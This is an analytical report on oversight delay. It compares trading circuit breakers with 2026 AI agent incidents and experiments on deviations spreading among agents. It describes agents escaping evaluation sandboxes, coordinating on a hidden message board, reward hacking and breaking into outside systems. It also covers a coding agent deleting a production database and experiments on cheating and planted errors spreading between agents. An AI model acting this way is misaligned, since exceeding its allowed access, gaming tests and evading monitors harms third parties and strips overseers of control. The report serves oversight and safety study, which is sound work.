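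Golub and colleagues attributed 68 percent of 5,140 spikes in four turbulent months to sweep orders and 5 percent to exchanges' automatic routing. They could not classify the rest. They still suspect that fast traders sent most of the sweep orders, so they disagree with Johnson and colleagues mainly about the mechanism.

The cause of a spike determines which remedy could work. If algorithms trigger each other's trades, a sufficiently fast corrector might interrupt them. If one trader's burst of orders empties an exchange's list of offers, the price jumps suddenly, and only a check before the orders go out can prevent the jump. The evidence favours sudden jumps for most of the spikes, though the cause of more than a quarter of those in Golub and colleagues' sample remains unsettled. The effects can outlast even a brief jump, as the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across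 exchanges more than doubled in the minute after a spike.

More recent data also point to gaps in supply and demand. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 spikes in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. Of the 2021 spikes, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, as traders who had bet against shares rushed to buy them back. Larger price jumps tended to come with smaller trading volumes, which suggests few offers were available. Henrichs and colleagues note that human traders can also create such gaps by cancelling their offers. A spike too fast for people to correct may therefore have begun with an ordinary human decision.

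### Price bands and pre-trade limits

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that US regulators started a trial of pauses for individual shares in June 2010. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace them in 2013. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 percent either way for large companies and wider for others. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on all exchanges, so orders can't move to another exchange as they did in 2010.

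The band immediately limits how far the price can deviate, and the pause gives people time to decide what the share is worth. The 15-second wait keeps a momentary gap in offers from stopping trading.

The *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Software runs this approval gate, so it can work at the speed of the trading system. Each broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

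Knight was already subject to this rule when its router failed. Its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million more than 14 months after the failure, in its first enforcement action under the rule. Enforcement at that pace can change how other brokers prepare, but Knight's own software would have had to block the faulty orders.

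### Whether the pauses work

The best-known success is the five-second trading pause of 2010. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to bring in new orders. CME has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it, since the price was still falling milliseconds before the pause and steadied when trading resumed. Even a short pause could interrupt the cascade of stop orders, because waiting orders could meet new buyers in an auction instead of using up whatever buy orders were left.

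The pause did not restore the market to normal. FIA, a futures industry association, citing CFTC staff, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon closed, but the number of offers near the current price stayed much lower than before. A second large seller in the next few minutes might have caused another fall. With only one such event, nobody can say how far prices would have dropped without the pause.

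In December 2018, CME paused stock index futures several times, for ten seconds each, during a sharp fall at the start of an overnight session. The exchange said this prevented harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). It may have, but the first pause did not end the disturbance, since more were needed. A pause stops a cascade, but traders with good reason to sell will still want to sell afterwards.

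The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell more than 1,000 points in early trading, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* notes. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, and some securities paused repeatedly. Most of the 471 were funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The pauses hindered some of these traders from correcting prices, because they could not make these trades reliably while the fund or some of the shares in its basket had stopped trading.

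Trading pauses seem to work best when they interrupt a short mechanical cascade and leave those who can correct it free to act. The evidence is a handful of episodes in markets that differed in many other ways.

### Differences between markets and AI agents

Markets have several advantages that overseers of AI agents often lack. A price is a single number that everyone can see, and a sudden fall attracts buyers who profit from correcting it. This is largely why prices could recover within half an hour in 2010. Nobody profits in the same way from finding and repairing records that an agent has corrupted.

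Exchanges can also cancel some trades. In 2010, Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from the earlier price. This limited the damage from trades such as those in Accenture at one cent, but Knight still had to bear its loss. Some mistakes made by an AI agent cannot be undone.

The five-second pause stopped the whole E-mini market because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Shares traded on 13 public exchanges and more than 200 other venues, according to Golub and colleagues, and when trading slowed on one of them, orders moved to the rest. Stopping a fault among AI agents that run on many companies' computers would be more like stopping the share market in 2010, before its venues had a common pause.

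## Incident reports: how long AI agents acted before being stopped

Records of AI agent incidents are patchier than those of trading failures, but in the summer of 2026 two AI companies published accounts detailed enough to measure how long their agents acted before anything stopped them. In the longest account, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

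### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. While looking for ways to cheat, agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. Some of these tasks may have been impossible.

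| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders let the run continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; repairs begin |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
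| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the evaluation |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

On 27 June, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Suspicious network activity is normal in a hacking test, which may be why it did not alarm them. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet a month earlier, around 26 May.

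The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July, and an investigation then found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement and closed the routes they had used. Leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how much the messages between agents mattered. When the evaluations resumed, agents still had the same reasons to look for flaws, and they found another way out, reaching the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

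METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The first run they studied began about three hours before the agents reached the internet. Early on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others joined the attack. Less than 13 hours after they could first run their own commands there, the agents had administrator access across several groups of machines.

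OpenAI's staff did not stop the intrusion. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an unrelated process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

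### Noticing, deciding and acting

If we measure the delay from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, to when the first runs stopped, almost all of it was spent noticing the problem.

| Part of the delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Deciding | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders start stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
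| Acting on the evaluation | 19 July, 17:37 | New runs fully blocked, 20 July | At most 30 hours |
| Acting on the model family | 19 July, 17:37 | Last known version shut down, 29 July | About 10 days |

The delay could also be measured from 26 June, when the agents gained administrator access to the server. Staff received an alert within 28 hours of that, and most of the next three weeks of delay resulted from their decision to let the run continue. A faster alert would not have changed that decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

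The five and a half hours on 19 July were also harmful because, by then, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, at 14:43, gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account eight hours later.

Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then had to find every running copy of the models involved. It reported the model family shut down on 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but found another version still running on 29 July.

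### The agents' pace

The message board that the agents used for most of the attack began at about 23:00 on 8 July. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on it in the first three hours. Anyone reading the messages as they arrived would have had an average of nine seconds for each. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a general cheat within four hours. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve secret data from the program it was attacking. The cheat let agents work out this data for any task without doing the task.

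By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of one every six seconds. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely because they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the secret data. They spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scoring worked. If the agents had known that OpenAI ran no such check, they might have submitted their answers within hours, and the result would have been false test scores instead of a break-in.

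When the first agent obtained data from Hugging Face, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack, and that share rose to more than 90 percent during the day. If the rise took eleven hours, the number of attackers doubled about every five hours on average, though it could not have kept doubling because few agents were left to join. With that doubling time, Åström's rule of thumb would allow a loop delay of about two and a half hours. OpenAI's third alert came more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face.

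Working out what had happened was also slow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and found that the agents often made errors or missed what mattered.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what the monitor needed to find. The alert of 27 June had reached staff two weeks before the breach, so such a page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

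Under its new response targets, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the page.

Under these rules, uncertainty pauses the run instead of letting it continue. Baum and Laux describe the same reversal between a veto window and an approval gate, although here the agents have already been acting for some time. If the rules had applied to the alert of 19 July, the two half-hours would have ended in a pause by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the stored secrets. If the number of attackers doubles every five hours, it grows by about 15 percent in one hour.

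The rules might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders had found that the activity was real and came from a test, and they might have dismissed the alert well within the half-hour. Because much depends on what counts as a false alarm, OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. These include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the responders saw signs of both that day.

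The targets do not cover the whole loop delay. The first half-hour starts when a monitor flags the activity, which may be long after the activity began. A pause also has to reach every affected run, and OpenAI is still developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. Pausing in doubtful cases will also interrupt some harmless work, and if that happens often, staff may become quicker to dismiss alerts.

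### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September. In all four, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The agents worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

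| Model | What it did | What ended the run | When Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and collected passwords | It used up its budget | August, about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely | July review |
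| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The session timed out | July review |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems near its intended target | It recognised a real company and stopped | July review |

According to Anthropic, no one stopped any of these runs while it was under way. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations the same day and identified the first three incidents the next day, but the earliest of them dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

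The July search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A company can learn what its agents did from periodic reviews on this scale, but in all four incidents the review came too late to limit the harm.

The fastest outside correction came from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's systems could act quickly because they only had to detect a dangerous package, without determining that an AI agent had published it or why. Removing the package did not stop the agent, which was preparing another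 one when its session ended.

The internal research model stopped its attack by itself, but that may have been luck. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point at which it had recognised a real company, and it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of attempts. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command for quitting did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. A working command might have prevented the break-in without anyone having to notice a problem.

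Anthropic also took time to understand the causes. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matched what the company wanted. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real or pursued the task recklessly. A company that acted only on the July explanation would have closed the internet connection and left the models unchanged.

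### A deletion in nine seconds

The cyber evaluations ran long enough for someone to intervene, but a data deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, took only nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. According to the company's founder, Crane, a coding agent deleted the live customer database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

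PocketOS discovered the loss itself, and Crane published an account the next day. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, which is 12,000 times as long as the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry, has an AI-generated summary that lists significant data loss, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* says that the company eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own explanation.

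The agent deviated suddenly rather than gradually. To stop it, someone watching would have had to read the command, understand it and react within seconds. Pausing the agent after the request had gone out would probably have done nothing. A required confirmation could have prevented the deletion, and backups that the agent's access key could not delete would have made it much less serious. According to The Verge, the company had not realised that the key allowed this kind of access.

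### What case reports leave out

These published cases probably make oversight look slower than it usually is, because when an engineer stops an agent within a minute, before it does any harm, there is usually no incident to report. Some cases with no known harm are still reported. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which found 19 such instances in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. The agents did not succeed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

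Unnoticed incidents are also missing, and they would have the longest delays. Anthropic's incidents could have remained unnoticed if OpenAI had not published its own. Nobody can tell from the published cases whether quick successes or unnoticed failures are more common.

Nearly all the agents in these cases were taking hacking tests without the safeguards that companies use in their products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The cases therefore give little idea of how often ordinary agents behave this way.

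The companies also decided what outside investigators could examine. OpenAI limited METR to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the later attack on its infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that no unmarked redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

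METR's evidence is therefore strongest on how fast the agents acted. Information about how fast people responded, including the decision of 27 June and the hours lost on 19 July, comes from OpenAI's own account. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

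## Measurements: how deviations grow and spread among AI agents

The share of agents attacking Hugging Face rose from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths within a day. If the agents led each other to join the attack, the deviation amplified itself and the strict limits on delay apply. If each agent decided independently, the number of attackers might have risen more steadily, giving a slow corrector a better chance. Several experiments from 2026 test whether agents pick up misconduct and errors from each other, and a few allow a rough estimate of the growth rate.

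### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted a program that failed the test, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

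In most of the experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
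|---|---|
| No team and no shared file | 7% |
| An empty file, and a sentence stating that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. When the automatic check assigned the label instead, most agents copied even a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the cheat shows them how to pass a faulty test that no honest program could pass. Even after a rejection, other agents can still read that method in the file.

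Warnings from honest agents worked well only if the cheat did not already have an accepted label. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82 percent copied one with an accepted label.

A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

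### Why copying amplifies itself

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each network had one agent planted to cheat, 64 planted to always submit honest code, and 191 free to choose. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first of two programming problems, 11 percent of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others cheated 2 percent of the time.

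Copying amplifies itself because six other agents can see each new cheater. If a small share x of the free agents cheats, about 6x of the agents would have a cheating neighbour, or 4.5x after allowing for the planted honest agents. If 44 percent of these cheat in the next round, the new share is about 2x. Cheating should therefore double roughly every round while it is rare.

The measured growth was slower. Going from 11 to 30 percent is a 2.7-fold increase in three rounds, so the average doubling time was

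3 × ln 2 / ln 2.7 ≈ 2.1 rounds

Much of the difference arises because cheating agents share neighbours. Once a tenth of the agents are cheating, many agents have two or more cheating neighbours, and the second adds little to the spread. Repeating the calculation with random overlap gives 20, 28 and 34 percent in the next three rounds, and a ceiling of about 39 percent. Cheating reached 34 percent in the networks with random links and 26 percent in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, which increases the overlap. However, the experiment had little statistical power to detect this difference.

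The estimate is rough for other reasons too. The planted cheater's six neighbours make up at most 3 percent of the free agents, so most of the initial 11 percent cannot have copied it. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the file was empty. Some of the later growth may therefore have come from agents seeing teammates fail, not from copying. With only the first and last figures, it is also hard to tell a doubling from a constant rise of about six percentage points a round.

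Vaid does not say how long a round lasted, so the doubling time cannot be converted into minutes. If cheating doubles every round, Åström's rule of thumb allows a loop delay of about half a round, so a corrector who waits for the next round's results before acting is too slow.

Growth also depends on the task and on what agents carry over. In the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents who had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

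### The attackers' share in July 2026

Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*, and it was also the motive in the attack on Hugging Face. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) includes an hourly series of the share of agents taking part. The share stayed between 20 and 24 percent for 32 hours, until late on 10 July. It then reached 50 percent at hour 129.5 of the series and 85 percent six hours later, and levelled off at 92 percent.

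When agents copy each other, the share taking part cannot keep doubling once few are left to join, but the odds (the number taking part divided by the number not taking part) can. The odds rose from 1 at a share of 50 percent to 5.7 at 85 percent in six hours, which is 2.5 doublings, or one every 2.4 hours. At that pace, going from 22 to 92 percent would take 12.7 hours, and the rise in the series took about 13 hours.

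If copying caused the rise, the number of attackers would double in 2.4 hours at the start, when nearly everyone was still uninvolved. The earlier estimate of five hours is longer because it averages over the whole rise, including its slow end. With a doubling time of 2.4 hours, Åström's rule allows a loop delay of up to about 70 minutes. A corrector that responds only to the size of the deviation loses control once the delay reaches about three and a half hours.

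The 32-hour plateau is hard to explain by copying alone. With a fifth of the agents already attacking, copying at that pace should have led nearly all the others to join within about half a day. Agents made two discoveries during the plateau, and neither changed the share of agents attacking. The rise came after an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, so many agents may have reacted to the same news as they came across it. That could produce a similar curve without any agent copying another.

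Either way, someone measuring the growth rate during the plateau would have found it to be zero, so a past growth rate is a poor basis for deciding how quickly people need to respond.

### False claims in teams of agents

Agents can also pass on a mistake without any of them recognising it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for running teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams that had a reviewer.

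Their model has two main numbers. In each round, an agent adopts the error from a given teammate with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. If every agent reads m others, the error at first multiplies each round by about

1 − δ + β · m

For teams in which agents broadcast to each other, Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. In a team of four where everyone reads everyone else, m is 3 and the factor is about 2.1, so the number of agents with the error doubles in just under a round. Starting from one agent, two doublings reach the whole team. In the broadcast frameworks, nearly all agents adopted the error within three steps, leaving very little further spread for a human corrector to prevent.

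In a one-way chain of agents, by contrast, an error can reach every agent, but it moves forward one agent at a time and has no doubling time. How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In teams organised around a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached every agent, while one planted at the edge reached only 10 to 16 percent of them.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much wrong material the agents had produced before a correction. It was equivalent to 1.0 rounds of work when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. In this small test, the amount to clean up grew roughly in proportion to the delay, as it does with a steady drift.

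Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They used an evolutionary search to find messages that spread well, then sent them through chains of up to ten agents, in which each agent met the next only briefly. If a meeting passes on the idea with probability p, the idea spreads exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than five at p = 0.2. The growth rate per hour is unknown because it depends on how often agents meet.

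The ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general practice of recording the agents one had met. The original idea faded, but the share of agents passing something on did not fall. A monitor that searches for the original wording could therefore show a deviation shrinking while it keeps spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, several newer models resisted them, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

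### Shortcuts learned in training

A deviation can also grow within a single model during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident and found that the model probed systems outside its task more and more often as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp but had no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward.

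This process can amplify itself. Training can reward a shortcut only when an agent tries it, so a shortcut that agents try twice as often earns twice as many rewards, which makes them try it even more. Its use stops growing when developers close the loophole, penalise the behaviour or run out of tasks where it earns rewards. OpenAI does not report a growth rate for the probing, so its doubling time is unknown. The company found the trend only when it reviewed its records after the incident, and by then the model had already learned the behaviour.

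In the same run, the total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A simple count of violations would not have shown this increase.

OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the unsanctioned message board. This could happen without any self-amplification. If an agent has the same small chance of turning to the board in each hour of work, working twice as long makes it about twice as likely to do so. Task difficulty mattered too, since nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved.

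### Errors within a long run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18 percent of the run, and the typical gap between an error and its visible result was 67 percent of the run. If the same proportions held for a ten-hour task, half of the errors would occur in the first 1.8 hours, and a typical error would go 6.7 hours before its result was visible.

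Wang and colleagues also recorded how each error persisted or spread. A run can appear in several rows of the table. The last column gives the closest match among the kinds of growth that matter for delay.

| Pattern | Failed runs | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: agents keep a wrong belief or result and reuse it | 74 | A jump that persists |
| Repeated exposure | 38 | Separate errors at a steady rate |
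| Drift | 36 | Steady drift |
| Cascade | 23 | Possible self-amplification |

Cascades appear in about a quarter of the failures. Nobody measured the size of the errors over time, so their growth rate is unknown, and some of the cascades may have been one-way chains.

The agents usually had the information they needed to correct themselves. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the contradiction, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief. Claude annotated the runs, and the step it chose as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59 percent of the runs that had one.

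*Inherited Goal Drift (2026)* found that recent agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from that goal, they often continued in the same direction. So an agent that is stable when tested alone may still pass on a deviation that began in another.

### Errors that stay small

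Many errors do not spread. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The task failed, but the damage was no greater at the end than after the first few steps. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared system. The sample is a poor basis for estimating how often agents recover, because it contains only failures.

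In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information either to one agent in a team or to all of them. Averaged over six ways of organising the team, an error given to one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answers by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. An error given to all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27. The result for one agent differs from that of Xie and colleagues probably because their notice had the authority of being in an agent's instructions, and that agent started the work. When all agents receive an error from one source, an overseer faces a sudden jump in errors, and correcting the source may be enough to stop new ones.

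Errors can shrink as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models revise an answer in turn and tracked individual claims between versions. The next model corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of the claims and made 7.3 percent worse. Over three models, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, partly because the models deleted some true statements. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 last, so some of the improvement may reflect differences between the models rather than the effect of revision.

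Agents that start to coordinate may still fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated part of the July incident with some agents that needed a key to finish their task and others that already had one. A single line in a configuration file mentioning a shared message board was enough for the agents without keys to start posting there. But none of the 233 agents with a key opened the board, so no agent received a key from another.

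## Measurements and models: how much people can review

Faults that agents copy from each other can double within hours, and a correction has to arrive within a fraction of that time. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to judge an item, but the item may first wait a long time in a queue. The wait depends heavily on how close the reviewer is to full capacity.

### How a review queue creates delay

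Suppose a reviewer checks flagged agent actions and can handle 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. If the actions arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the standard queueing formula for the average time from arrival to verdict is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

With 18 arrivals an hour, the average review delay is half an hour, and with 19.5 it is two hours. Above 20, the reviewer falls further behind for as long as that rate continues. The last column of the table applies Åström's rule of thumb to the review delay, leaving out the time needed to notice a problem and to act on the reviewer's decision.

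| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a verdict | Shortest doubling time the delay allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 21 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | None |

At 18 arrivals an hour, the reviewer averages six spare minutes an hour, yet items wait because they arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to check items that haven't arrived. The average time to a verdict is 30 minutes, but one item in twenty takes more than an hour and a half. If every check took exactly three minutes, the average would fall to about 17 minutes.

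An 8 percent rise in workload, from 18 to 19.5 items an hour, quadruples the average delay to two hours. A spreading fault can cause such a rise by itself. If it sets off three extra alerts an hour, a reviewer who was coping with 18 receives 21, and the backlog starts to grow just when a quick response matters most. A short trial may not reveal the problem, because a queue that starts empty at 19.5 items an hour takes hundreds of hours to reach the two-hour average.

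Adding a second reviewer at 18 arrivals an hour cuts the average time to a verdict from 30 minutes to less than four. Extra staff help far more here than in repairing a fault that keeps doubling, because here they remove most of the delay. Sorting the queue can also help. If two of the 18 items are urgent and the reviewer interrupts other work for them, they get a verdict within about three and a half minutes on average, provided that someone or something can identify them.

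### How many agents one person can supervise

If agents stop to wait for approval, they lose working time, but the backlog is limited because a waiting agent sends no further requests. Roboticists have studied how many machines one person can keep busy under these conditions.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. The *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can operate is the *fan-out*:

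fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

An agent that works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten such agents, a fan-out of ten. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then use both to calculate the effort each interaction takes.

The formula leaves out queueing. If ten such agents need attention at random moments, each waits an average of six minutes before the person gets to it. With twenty agents, the average wait is half an hour, longer than the agent's own working time. In practice, staffing has ranged from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

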